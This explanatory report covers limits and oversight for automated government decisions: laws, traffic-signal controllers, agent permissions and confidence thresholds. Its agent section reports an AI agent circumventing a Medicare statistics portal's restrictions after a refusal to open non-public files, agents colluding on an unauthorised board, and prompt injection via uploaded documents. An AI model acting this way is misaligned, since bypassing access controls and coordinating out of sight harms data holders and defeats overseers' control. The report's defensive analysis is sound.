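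The rules for the rest of the Australian government are not yet settled. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), counted 46 instances of legislation that authorised automated decisions, with inconsistent safeguards. The royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt recovery scheme, had earlier called for a consistent legal framework. The government has since put the Attorney-General in charge of one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The same article reports that Australia's information regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

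Kate Chaney, a member of Parliament from outside the government, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. The *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would apply one standard to all agencies. It would require them to disclose where they use automation, mandate human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and create a fast right to review. The bill can't pass the lower house without government votes, so for now it may be mainly useful for comparison with the Attorney-General's framework.

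### Should machines be kept away from discretion?

The case for a no-discretion rule is that people can easily apply it and check the results. An official can read the statute and see whether it leaves a choice. If it doesn't, each case has a correct answer, and a tribunal can check the computer's answer against it. Brennan and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary benefits. The first goes to everyone on a citizenship database, which a computer can check as well as a person can. The second is for citizens at risk of poverty, so someone has to assess the applicant's circumstances, and simple software will overlook unusual details that may decide the case. In a 2026 article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Santow and Sacher say they would worry less about the NDIS law if it covered only non-discretionary decisions.

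The rule also preserves the purpose of discretion. Legislators can't foresee every hardship, so they give officials a choice. The Attorney-General's Department warns that a system automating such a choice may inflexibly apply preset criteria to cases that an official should have judged individually.

The main objection to the no-discretion rule is that it gives legislators a reason to remove discretion, without requiring the resulting law to be fair. A government can't automate a sanction while the law excuses a claimant who had a good reason for missing an appointment. It can comply by deleting the excuse, so that two missed appointments always stop the payment. The computer may then decide, and a tribunal will find every decision correct, but a claimant who was in hospital is worse off than under a clumsy attempt to automate the old test.

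Supporters of automation add that human discretion is often less individual than it sounds. Agencies write manuals telling caseworkers how to use their discretion, and two caseworkers can still treat the same claimant differently. People can at least criticise a published decision tree, and it treats like cases alike. This is the best argument for the Australian approach, but it only works where the relevant circumstances are few and easy to establish, so it is much more convincing for decisions about a walking stick than for decisions about how much care a person needs.

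A rule about discretion doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The data may be wrong, and a fixed formula can be unlawful, as in Robodebt. An agency can also satisfy the rule on paper by keeping a person in a minor role. Brennan and colleagues describe a planned NDIS assessment in which staff would interview the participant and a tool would generate the support plan. Staff who disagreed with the plan couldn't amend it and could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The agency said this was not an automated system because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. But the tool would choose the outcome, so human judgement would be missing from the step where it matters most.

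A better rule would treat favourable and adverse decisions differently. Brennan and colleagues would generally bar automated discretion but allow it where the result is unambiguously to the person's benefit. Section 35a has no such exception, so a German authority can't use it to let software use discretion to waive a small fee, even though nobody who got the waiver would object. Software may waive fees too readily, so the exception needs a cap on the amount waived and regular checks on a sample of waivers. Refusals that call for judgement should stay with officials, and refusals under a fixed rule should go to an official whenever the claimant disputes the facts or reports something the rule doesn't cover.

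### Laws based on risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies alongside the GDPR and sorts systems by their intended purpose. Its Annex III list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. It also includes safety components in road traffic and electricity supply. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself, but the service can run without it. Software that charges a grid battery when power is cheap wouldn't normally qualify, but software that disconnects the battery before it overheats might.

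Two limits take many government systems out of this category. The Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so a benefits system of the kind Finland allows would fall outside it. AI is also exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The Act's preamble gives the example of sorting incoming documents into categories, so post-room software that sorts letters by subject may qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, which rules out software that sorts claimants by likely honesty.

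For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should prompt doubt. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. An agency could meet Article 14 by having staff monitor the system and intervene when needed, yet still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if no official took part in an individual refusal and no law authorised the automation.

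These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay doesn't affect Article 22, which has applied to benefits agencies since 2018.

Annex III doesn't list public procurement, so software that ranks bids isn't high-risk merely because a public body uses it to award a contract. Article 22 of the GDPR offers little protection here because the regulation protects living individuals. A company that loses a contract because of an automated ranking has no right under Article 22, though a sole trader may. Companies have to rely on procurement law, which requires equal treatment and sets deadlines for challenges.

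| Action | Article 22 of the GDPR | EU AI Act, if the software is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Routing a document | Rarely applies, as the effect is minor | Normally exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Refusing a benefit | Applies; a law must authorise full automation | High-risk |
| Ranking bids | May protect a sole trader, not a company | Not listed |
| Dispatching a battery | Rarely applies, as the decision isn't about a person | High-risk only as a safety component |
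| Changing a signal's timing | Rarely applies, for the same reason | High-risk only as a safety component |

In the US, federal agencies' use of AI is subject to memorandum M-25-21, which the president's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that this includes AI used in decisions on federal benefits and in safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as electricity grids. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for high-impact systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, trained operators, human oversight, a fail-safe and a route to human review or appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants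 a waiver.

The US test in M-25-21 applies whether or not a person signs the decision, so an agency can't avoid it by adding a nominal approver. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, while cities run most traffic signals and private companies or regional bodies run most of the grid. A later memorandum can also replace it without a vote in Congress, as M-25-21 replaced one from 2024.

None of these laws requires a person to approve each battery instruction or each change to a green light. They also don't specify how much power the battery may release or how short a pedestrian's crossing time may be, so the grid operator and the city have to set those limits before the system runs.

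## Setting limits the AI system cannot exceed, with traffic signals as the example

A signalled junction shows how a city can set limits that an AI system cannot exceed. Traffic engineers worked out most of these limits long before anyone proposed using AI to time the lights. An optimiser chooses how long each green should last, but a controller in the roadside cabinet changes the lights and applies minimum times, whatever the optimiser proposes. A separate conflict monitor checks the lights themselves and switches the junction to flashing mode if crossing streams of traffic both get a green.

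Whether the optimiser is a formula from the 1970s or a neural network trained in simulation, the minimum times and the monitor are fixed rules, so the city can be sure of the shortest a green light can be without understanding how the optimiser sets the timings.

### Eight kinds of limit

A list of permitted actions stops the system from doing something that nobody has assessed. At a junction, the optimiser may only lengthen or shorten a green light or switch between timing plans that engineers have approved. The list is practical because a junction has few possible actions. Eight traffic movements make 28 pairs, so an engineer can mark every pair as compatible or conflicting.

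A permitted action can still do harm in the wrong amount, so the controller also needs ranges and caps. A minimum green time stops the lights from changing before drivers have time to react. A maximum green time stops the optimiser from keeping the main road open while drivers on the side street wait indefinitely. Spending caps similarly limit how much purchasing software can spend.

Rate limits control how fast the system may move within its range. SCOOT, a British system dating from around 1980, usually shifts the end of a green by no more than four seconds at a time. If a detector fails and registers an empty road, the first mistake changes the green by only a few seconds, and engineers have some time to notice the drift. Ten such shifts in one direction still add up to 40 seconds, so a rate limit must be combined with a cap on the total change.

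Agencies can also limit what the optimiser's login allows. In the 2003 edition of its traffic manual, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) asked agencies to record all timing changes and let only authorised people make them. The equivalent for software is an account that can change green times only at the junctions in a trial, can't change yellow times, and expires when the trial ends. Narrow permissions limit the damage if someone steals the login or the software goes beyond its task. Expiry matters because staff easily forget about temporary access.

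A delay before an action takes effect gives people time to catch errors that a review would reveal. For example, a city could load new timing plans at noon and start them the next morning unless an engineer objects. A delay is impractical for second-by-second changes, and it helps only if an engineer reviews the plans before they start.

An independent checker, a fallback and a stop control matter when the other limits fail. The checker, here the conflict monitor, can reject a command or cut it off. The fallback is what the junction does next, and in the US it usually flashes red on every approach. The stop control lets a person trigger the fallback for a reason no rule anticipated, such as a burst water main. Roundabout Tech's *Part 4G Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, an unofficial copy of the US rules, allows a monitor or a manual switch to start flashing mode at any moment,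 while programmed changes must wait for set points in the cycle.

### The times a controller enforces

US cities take their timings from the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), the national standard for signs and signals on public roads. FHWA (2023) issued the 11th edition, which took effect in January 2024. States can amend it, as California did in the *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (Caltrans, 2026), so a city should check its own state's current text.

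The values below come from four sources. The yellow time is from Delaware's administrative code. NCUTCD (2004), a national committee that proposes changes to the manual, recommended the limit on all-red time, when every approach has a red light. The walk times are from University of Idaho teaching material, and the basis for minimum green is from FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, which a second edition has since replaced. The yellow and all-red figures are guidance, so an engineer may depart from them with good reason.

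| Interval | Value | Failure it stops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum green | Set for each approach from drivers' expectations and the queue | Lights change before waiting cars can move off | FHWA |
| Yellow | 3 to 6 seconds, longer on faster roads | A driver can neither stop in time nor reach the junction before red | Delaware |
| All-red | No more than 6 seconds, except on one-lane, two-way roads | The limit prevents needless waiting; the interval itself lets the junction clear | NCUTCD |
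| Walk signal | At least 4 to 7 seconds | People have no time to step off the kerb | University of Idaho |
| Pedestrian clearance | Long enough to cross the road | Traffic starts while someone is still crossing | University of Idaho |

Engineers calculate the length of the yellow light from the speed of the traffic. A driver travelling at speed *v* who brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. A driver who is slightly too close to stop has to cover about that distance at speed *v*, which takes *v*/2*a* seconds. Engineers usually add a second for reaction and assume braking of about 3 metres per second squared. This gives a yellow of 3.2 seconds at 30 miles per hour and 4.7 seconds at 50.

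The pedestrian times can make a green much longer than the optimiser proposed. The MUTCD normally assumes people walk at 3.5 feet, or 1.07 metres, per second, so an 18-metre road needs about 17 seconds of clearance. With a seven-second walk signal, the crossing takes 24 seconds. If somebody has pressed the button and the optimiser proposes a ten-second green for the traffic alongside, the controller extends the green to fit the crossing.

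An optimiser that minimises delay should have no control over the length of the yellow, because it could gain by shortening it to give the next green more time. FHWA credits well-timed yellows with cutting red-light running by 36 to 50 per cent and total crashes by 8 to 14 per cent. Those figures come from road safety work, not tests of AI, but they suggest how much safety a city could lose by letting software shorten the yellow. The MUTCD forbids varying the yellow from cycle to cycle within one timing plan. Delaware's code lets it differ between plans, so if the optimiser picks the plan, engineers need to check the yellow in every plan.

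### The conflict monitor as an independent checker

The controller enforces these times only while it works properly. The 2000 manual, a copy of which is held by ODOT, a state transport department, defines the controller unit as the part that selects and times the lights, and the conflict monitor as a device that detects and responds to conflicting signals and improper voltages. Because the monitor measures what reaches the lamps, it can catch a fault that the controller's software would miss, such as a short circuit that lights a green light the software has turned off.

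When a signal malfunctions, the response is deliberately crude. FDOT (2018), Florida's transport department, requires the signal to start flashing immediately, without a clearance interval first. TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red on every approach, which drivers treat as a stop sign. Traffic then moves slowly, and pedestrians lose their walk signal until a technician arrives. False alarms are therefore disruptive, and a city that gets many of them may be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive when it should repair the fault.

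Engineers call the general form of this arrangement runtime assurance. A complex controller runs the process, a simple monitor checks it as it runs, and a simple backup takes over when the monitor detects trouble. Engineers then only have to prove that the monitor and the backup are safe, and both can be small enough to test thoroughly. This is particularly useful when the controller is a neural network, whose behaviour they can't test in every situation.

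The monitor has to act while the backup can still keep things safe. This is easy at a junction, because the signals can switch to flashing red at any time. A driverless vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so its monitor has to intervene at least 40 metres before the obstacle. Grid operators likewise run security checks before issuing an instruction.

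Law and technical standards offer some support for this approach. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that oversight measures under the EU's AI Act include, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system itself can't override. They also cite a 2024 technical report on functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. Neither document specifies where a city should set its limits.

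A monitor can be separate from the system it checks and still share its mistakes. If a technician wrongly marks two conflicting greens as compatible, the monitor will allow both at once. If the controller and the monitor are both set up from the same incorrect map of the junction, the monitor won't catch the errors that result. The people who run the optimiser shouldn't be able to edit the monitor's settings, and a technician should regularly create a conflict on a test bench to check that the monitor reacts.

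### SCOOT, SCATS, Surtrac and Green Light

Several kinds of optimiser can work inside these limits. SCOOT uses detectors some distance before the junction to predict queues, then makes small changes to green times, cycle length and the coordination between neighbouring junctions. SCATS, developed in New South Wales, uses detectors at the stop line and adjusts each approach's share of green according to how fully traffic used it. Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, plans green times at each junction for the vehicles approaching it and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. All three began as optimisers with human-designed rules, and all three change the lights without human approval, with an engineer on the loop at most.

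Google's Green Light only gives advice. It uses driving data from Google Maps to model the traffic at a junction and recommends changes to the signal timing. A city engineer decides whether to make them.

The engineer's approval adds little protection against a collision, because the controller and the monitor enforce the same limits with or without it. It is more useful for judging who gains and loses, since an engineer can refuse a change that helps traffic on the main road but harms people crossing it. Approval also takes time, so Green Light can improve a plan that is wrong every weekday morning but can't react to a crash that has just happened, as SCOOT, SCATS and Surtrac can.

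The best-known field results come largely from the organisations that developed the systems. The UK's Transport and Road Research Laboratory, which helped develop SCOOT, found in early trials in Glasgow and Coventry that the system cut delay by about 12 per cent compared with up-to-date fixed plans. Surtrac's developers tested it in 2012 at nine junctions in Pittsburgh by driving set routes before and after they switched it on. They reported that travel times fell by about 25 per cent and waiting time by about 40 per cent. Google said in 2023 that Green Light could cut stops by up to 30 per cent and emissions at junctions by up to 10 per cent.

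These figures don't show that Surtrac is twice as good as SCOOT, because the result depends heavily on the old timings, and a plan that nobody has revised for years is easy to improve on. A before-and-after comparison can also pick up changes in the season or the amount of traffic. "Up to" describes the best result rather than the typical one. Test drives and map data provide very little information about people waiting to cross. A better trial would switch the system on and off in alternate weeks and have someone with no stake in the result measure everyone's delay.

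An optimiser can instead learn its rules through reinforcement learning, in which software tries timings in a simulator and keeps those that score highest on a measure its designers chose. A city could put the trained system in the same position as SCOOT, under the same controller and monitor. The minimum times would still hold in traffic the simulator never produced, but they wouldn't correct a bad measure. If the score counted only cars, training would not reward the system for shortening pedestrians' waits.

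### Safe timings that are still unfair

A plan can meet every minimum in the table and still treat people badly, for example by using long cycles. Each cycle loses perhaps ten seconds to yellow and all-red, when hardly anyone moves. That is a sixth of a 60-second cycle but only a twelfth of a 120-second one, so an optimiser set to move as many cars as possible will often lengthen the cycle at busy times.

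The longer cycle makes pedestrians wait longer. If they arrive at random and can only start crossing during a walk signal of *W* seconds in a cycle of *C* seconds, their average wait is (*C* − *W*)²/2*C*. With a seven-second walk signal, that comes to 23 seconds in the 60-second cycle and 53 in the 120-second one. The longest wait rises from 53 seconds to 113. These longer waits may also become a safety problem. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, a standard US reference, warns that pedestrians grow impatient after about 30 seconds and become likely to cross against the signal. The conflict monitor can't detect this problem because the lights are working correctly.

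The minimum clearance may also be too short for some people. An older person who walks at 0.8 metres per second needs more than 22 seconds to cross the 18-metre road. If they start crossing just as the walk signal ends, they will still be about four metres short when the 17-second clearance runs out, even though the controller has kept to its limit. A city can set a longer clearance near a hospital or a care home, but someone has to know who uses the crossing.

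Congestion that moves elsewhere is harder to see. Suppose new timings save 20 seconds for each of 1,000 drivers on a main road but delay each of 300 drivers on the side streets by 60 seconds. Drivers on the main road save 20,000 seconds in total and those on the side streets lose 18,000, so the city gains almost nothing. A study that measures only the main road will still show a success. If the extra queue forms beyond the last detector, the optimiser has no data about it either.

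A city can turn some fairness concerns into limits, such as a cap on how long pedestrians wait after pressing the button or on the queue on a side street. It can also change what the optimiser counts, for example by giving a bus with 40 passengers more weight than a car with one. But it can't reduce fairness entirely to caps, because a shorter wait on one road usually means a longer wait on another. Elected officials should decide that trade-off in public, and engineers should then measure the effect on the surrounding streets as well as on the road they set out to improve.

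### AI agents with files and tools

A junction's 28 pairs of movements fit on one sheet of paper, but nobody can draw up such a list for an AI agent that can write code, send email and browse the web. The single action "send an email" covers every possible message to every possible recipient. A list of permitted tools therefore specifies an agent's permitted behaviour much less precisely than a list of permitted greens specifies a junction's.

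Writing a limit into an agent's instructions does not guarantee that the agent will obey it. An agency might tell its agent never to change a bank account number, and the agent may comply in every test. But the instruction is only part of the text that the model uses to produce its next output. Other text, such as a misleading sentence in a document that a claimant has uploaded, can lead the agent to break the limit. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) states that "prompts are not enforceable constraints". It raises the same objection to penalties in training, which make a forbidden action less likely without ruling it out.

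Dai and colleagues conclude that the model's output should count as a proposal, which a separate set of rules accepts or refuses. The traffic signal optimiser and controller already divide the work this way. Dai and colleagues also want engineers to build constraints into the model itself, so that it produces fewer unworkable proposals. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the approach in a working agency, so it doesn't justify removing the outside check.

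Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, explain how to build such checks for public bodies. An agency first decides which tools the agent gets, then restricts what each one can do, a step they call tool fencing. A search tool might reach only one collection of documents, and a tool that updates records might reject any entry in a field that only officials may fill in. The tool's code enforces the limit, so if the model tries to change the bank account number, whatever the reason, the call fails before anything reaches the database.

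For changes to official records, Safin and Balta recommend write staging, in which the agent writes a draft and a separate step makes it final. Staff can discard a bad draft without touching the real record. This resembles the delay on new timing plans, but the delay ends after a set time, while a draft can wait until somebody approves it. They also distinguish a checkpoint, where the work always stops for a person, from escalation, where the agent decides whether to stop. A checkpoint suits any step the agency already knows is serious.

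One of their own examples shows that these controls can let mistakes through. A system that matches applicants to public funding uses an agent to turn each programme's written criteria into rules that a computer can run. The rules run in a sandbox, a closed environment that prevents them from reaching other systems, but no person approves each rule. If the agent misreads a condition, the sandbox will still run the faulty rule, which hides a grant from people who are entitled to it. Applicants can correct their own details before the search, but that won't help them find a mistake in the rule. Someone should check a sample of the rules against the original criteria.

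Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many harmless steps. An agent that may send one claimant's record to an outside verification service could send 10,000 records, one by one, so it needs a daily cap as well as a check on each message. Some combinations of permissions also need their own rules. An agent that can both read confidential files and write to a public website can leak the files, even though each permission is reasonable by itself. Giving the two tasks to separate agents with separate credentials is usually the simplest solution.

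Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant writing in the Mail & Guardian, suggests that every AI agent used in public services should have a written "authority budget". It would state what the agent may read, what changes it may propose, who may receive information and which decisions need an official. He also wants temporary permissions, logs that the agent can't rewrite, and a way for officials to revoke access without the system's cooperation. To meet the last requirement, the stop control should cancel the agent's credentials, which works whatever the agent does, because a stop command would depend on the agent reading and obeying it.

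Tsipursky also proposes that outsiders test the limits before launch by planting conflicting instructions and invitations to skip an approval. This is sensible because a limit that looks complete on paper may still fail in practice. He cites the OpenAI security evaluation in which agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board.

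### The Medicare portal

Something similar happened to an Australian government website in June 2026. As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. When the agent was refused some of the data it requested, it got around the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI said the breach was unintentional and that its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

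The portal's security measures were outside the model, but the agent got through a weakness in them, and nothing on OpenAI's side stopped it either. A limit has to be outside the model, and it also has to withstand a system that keeps trying other routes after a refusal. A public body should test its websites against such systems, because it cannot control the instructions that other organisations give their agents.

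OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, were both slow to respond. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing past activity and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon.

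White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to Australian parliamentarians in October. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he said the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said the alarm let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another case of improper access within 48 hours.

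That is a large improvement on 83 days, though it is the company's own account. An alarm still puts a person on the loop only after the agent has made the connection. A network rule that allows only approved sites would block the connection. This rule suits an agent that works with three government databases, but it suits a research agent much less well, because a research agent's job is to find sites that nobody has listed. The developer could let a research agent read public pages but not change them, and cut its access automatically when the alarm goes off.

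In November the Australian government accepted every recommendation of a review into the breach. AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties, Jose reports. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until it passes, an agency in Services Australia's position will depend on the developer choosing to report a breach and on the agency's own staff reading the report quickly.

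## Letting the machine settle routine classifications

In clerical sorting, an agency can vary a system's authority from one item to the next. The software gives each item a confidence score, handles those above a set threshold and sends the rest to staff. With a threshold of 90 per cent, post-room software might forward a letter headed "change of address" without review and leave a rambling three-page complaint for a clerk.

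The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has worked this way since its 2014 survey of workplace injuries. Employers describe each injury in a few words, and the Bureau converts the descriptions into standard codes to count injuries by type. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet gym floor and fractured an arm. The case gets one code for the job (janitor) and others for the fracture, the arm, the fall and the floor.

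The Bureau's first model learned from old cases how strongly particular words and pairs of words went with each code. For a new case, it calculated a probability for every possible code. The model then assigned the most probable code if its probability exceeded the threshold (Measure, 2017, *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*). Staff coded the other cases.

Some items are easy enough to classify without a score. About half of the diary entries in the Bureau's survey of household spending match a dictionary directly, according to Pollock's *Autocoding Open Ended Text into Item Codes in the CE Diary Survey*. A machine-learning model handles the rest, and Pollock expected it to flag 10 to 20 per cent of its predictions for a person to check. An agency should try the dictionary first, because staff can see why it gave an answer and correct the entry if it is wrong.

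### Checking the scores

A score of 90 per cent is useful only if the software is right about nine times in ten when it gives that score. Scores that match the real success rate are called well calibrated. A model's scores often look like probabilities without being well calibrated, so the agency has to check them.

The agency sets aside items that the model didn't train on and asks experienced staff to classify them. The staff shouldn't see the model's answers, because that could lead to automation bias. The agency then groups the items by score and counts how often the model was right in each group. The table gives invented results for 1,000 letters.

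| Model's score | Letters checked | Sent to the right team | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| 90–95% | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| 80–90% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Below 80% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The scores are reliable from 90 per cent up, but between 80 and 90 per cent they overstate the model's accuracy. The agency can adjust the scores to fit the results, or leave them unchanged and choose the threshold from the right-hand column.

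Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. This one is right about 88 per cent of the time. If it gave every letter a score of 88 per cent, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from the scores which letters to check. The agency should also repeat the test for groups such as handwritten letters, because overconfidence in one group can cancel out underconfidence in another.

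### When a review is worth its cost

Where to put the threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Suppose the machine has a probability *p* of getting an item wrong and a reviewer has a probability *q* of getting the same item wrong. An error costs *C* and a review costs *r*. If the machine settles the item, the expected cost is *pC*. If a person reviews it, the agency pays for the review and still risks an error, so the expected cost is *r* + *qC*. Automation is cheaper when

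*pC* < *r* + *qC*, or equivalently *p* − *q* < *r*/*C*.

The machine can therefore be somewhat worse than the reviewer and still be cheaper. How much worse depends on the cost of a review relative to the cost of an error.

If sending a letter to the wrong team costs £20 and reviewing it costs £2, the ratio is 2/20, so the rule tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points between the machine's error rate and the clerks'. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) If clerks misroute 2 per cent of such letters, the machine can misroute up to 12 per cent. In the table above, letters that score 90 to 95 per cent have an error rate of 8 per cent and pass, while those that score between 80 and 90 have an error rate of 25 per cent and fail, so a threshold of 90 per cent is about right.

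Now suppose a wrong benefit refusal costs £8,000 and reviewing a refusal costs £40. The tolerated gap is then 40/8,000, or half a percentage point. If officials wrongly refuse 3 per cent of these claims, the machine can wrongly refuse at most 3.5 per cent. An agency would need to check many thousands of decisions to tell those two rates apart, so it would struggle to show that its software qualified.

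The rule extends one that C. K. Chow worked out in a 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an item instead of guessing. Chow's rule is the special case in which the reviewer never makes a mistake, so *q* is zero and the machine should act only if *p* is below *r*/*C*. This gives a threshold of 90 per cent for the letter and 99.5 per cent for the refusal.

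The rule applies to each item or narrow band of scores, because an average can hide bad results near the threshold. For example, *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Census Bureau's software for coding people's jobs and industries had an error rate of about 6 per cent at a threshold of 0.82. That is also the highest error rate the Bureau allows its clerks. The 6 per cent is presumably an average over all the answers above the threshold. If the scores are well calibrated, an answer that scores exactly 0.82 has an 18 per cent chance of being wrong. That is 12 points higher than for a clerk who errs 6 per cent of the time, and it is acceptable only if an error costs less than about eight reviews. The real gap may be smaller, since clerks probably make more mistakes on hard answers too.

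Since late 2025, the Census Bureau has used this software, which it built on Meta's Llama language model. The machine sets both codes in 52 per cent of cases, up from 28 per cent under the old system. Clerks now get about 500,000 fewer cases a year.

The cost rule also assumes that the agency can buy as many reviews as it needs, but most agencies have a fixed number of staff. Recent research on "learning to defer" addresses this limit. For example, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) describes a method for dividing cases between a model and several reviewers, each of whom can take a limited number.

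When reviewers are scarce, they should take the cases where a review prevents the most harm, which are not always the ones where the machine is least confident. Suppose a clerk has time to check one of two letters. The first has a 30 per cent chance of going to the wrong team, which would cost £20, so a perfect review would save £6 on average. The second has only a 5 per cent chance, but it is an appeal with a deadline and a mistake would cost £2,000, so a perfect review would save £100 on average. The clerk should check the appeal, even though the machine is more confident about it.

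An agency with a growing backlog can reasonably lower the threshold for ordinary letters until its staff can keep up with the queue. It should not do so for benefit refusals, which should wait for an official while any existing payment continues.

### The injury coder's record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has unusually good evidence on whether its machine should have this authority. Its staff took a random sample of 1,000 cases from 2011, hid the original codes and gave each case to three experts in different regions. Experts in the national office then settled any disagreements. The Bureau could use the resulting codes to check both its manual process, which included later reviews and automatic checks, and a new neural network.

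*Deep neural networks* reports that the neural network made an average of 39 per cent fewer errors than the manual process. The table shows those results alongside the share of codes the machine assigned in two recent surveys, taken from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

| Coding task | Manual process right | Neural network right | Machine's share, 2022 | Machine's share, 2023 |
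|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68% | 79% | 83% | 89% |
| Nature of injury | 80% | 91% | 95% | 72% |
| Part of body | 84% | 92% | 95% | 82% |
| Event | 52% | 70% | 93% | 81% |
| Source | 63% | 76% | 92% | 84% |
| Secondary source | 79% | 85% | 94% | 79% |

Some of the figures are low because the descriptions are unclear. A "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes, and the experts agreed with one another only 70.4 per cent of the time on average. The Bureau tested its own model, so an outside replication would be useful, but blind coding by several experts is still a demanding test. The accuracy figures are for the 2017 model, which the Bureau has since replaced with a newer transformer model.

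The machine beats the manual process on every task, but only on average. Human coders may still do better on the cases that are hardest for the machine. Measure's slides describe how to find the point at which they do. Staff try every threshold from 0 to 100 per cent, using the machine's code above it and the human code below it, and see which combination best matches the expert codes. This method considers only quality, so it is equivalent to the cost rule with free reviews. The Bureau says it fixes the threshold in advance but gives no figure.

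It also widened the machine's authority slowly. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) reports that the machine at first only helped to review codes that people had assigned. In the 2014 survey it assigned 26 per cent of occupation codes and no codes of any other kind. By 2019 it handled all six tasks and assigned about 85 per cent of codes, rising to about 92 per cent for 2021 and 2022.

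The coder is still in use. The Department of Labor's *SI Use Case Inventory*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", lists it as deployed and not high-impact. That rating is sensible because a wrong code slightly distorts a national statistic but does not harm the injured worker.

### Where the rule fails

The cost rule treats each error as a separate loss, but a machine can make the same mistake in many cases. If it misroutes 200 letters out of 10,000, the error rate is 2 per cent however the mistakes are distributed. They are a nuisance if they are scattered, but if all 200 letters come from tenants who used the same housing form, one team never hears from any of them and the whole group may miss a deadline.

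An agency can look for such clusters by measuring accuracy within each category. When Measure gave rare codes as much weight as common ones in scoring the injury coders, the neural network got 56 out of 100 for occupation, well below its 79 per cent accuracy, and the manual process got 46. Rare jobs were harder for both, but the machine is more likely to repeat the same error on them. If it always files one rare job under a more common one, the statistics for the rare job will be wrong even if average accuracy is high.

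A high score is also least trustworthy on items unlike anything in the training data. The injury model has to divide 100 per cent among the codes it was trained on, so it may give a new illness a high probability of being an old one. In 2020 the Bureau used a crude word search to send every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, whatever score the model gave, and the machine's share of occupation codes fell from 90 to 65 per cent. Once the Bureau had added Covid cases to the training data, the machine could code them too.

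New categories can cause a similar problem. In the 2023 survey the Bureau adopted a new version of its injury classification, and the machine's share fell in all five tasks that use it. Its share of occupation codes, which come from a separate classification, rose. The Bureau doesn't give a cause, but Measure had warned in 2017 that a new classification might leave too few examples to train on and require a return to manual coding. If so, the threshold worked as it should by leaving more of the coding to people where the machine had fewer examples to learn from.

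Mistakes in high-scoring items are hard to find because reviewers normally see only low-scoring ones. Ensley Tan, a consultant at the software company SAS, calls this "a defence of the gaps" in GovInsider's *Is government ready for AI that acts, not just advises?*, an article written by SAS. People supervise the few cases where the AI is weakest, and the organisation treats that as control over the whole system. Measure's slides recommend holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the model against them. The sample has to include high-scoring items to catch the mistakes that reviewers miss.

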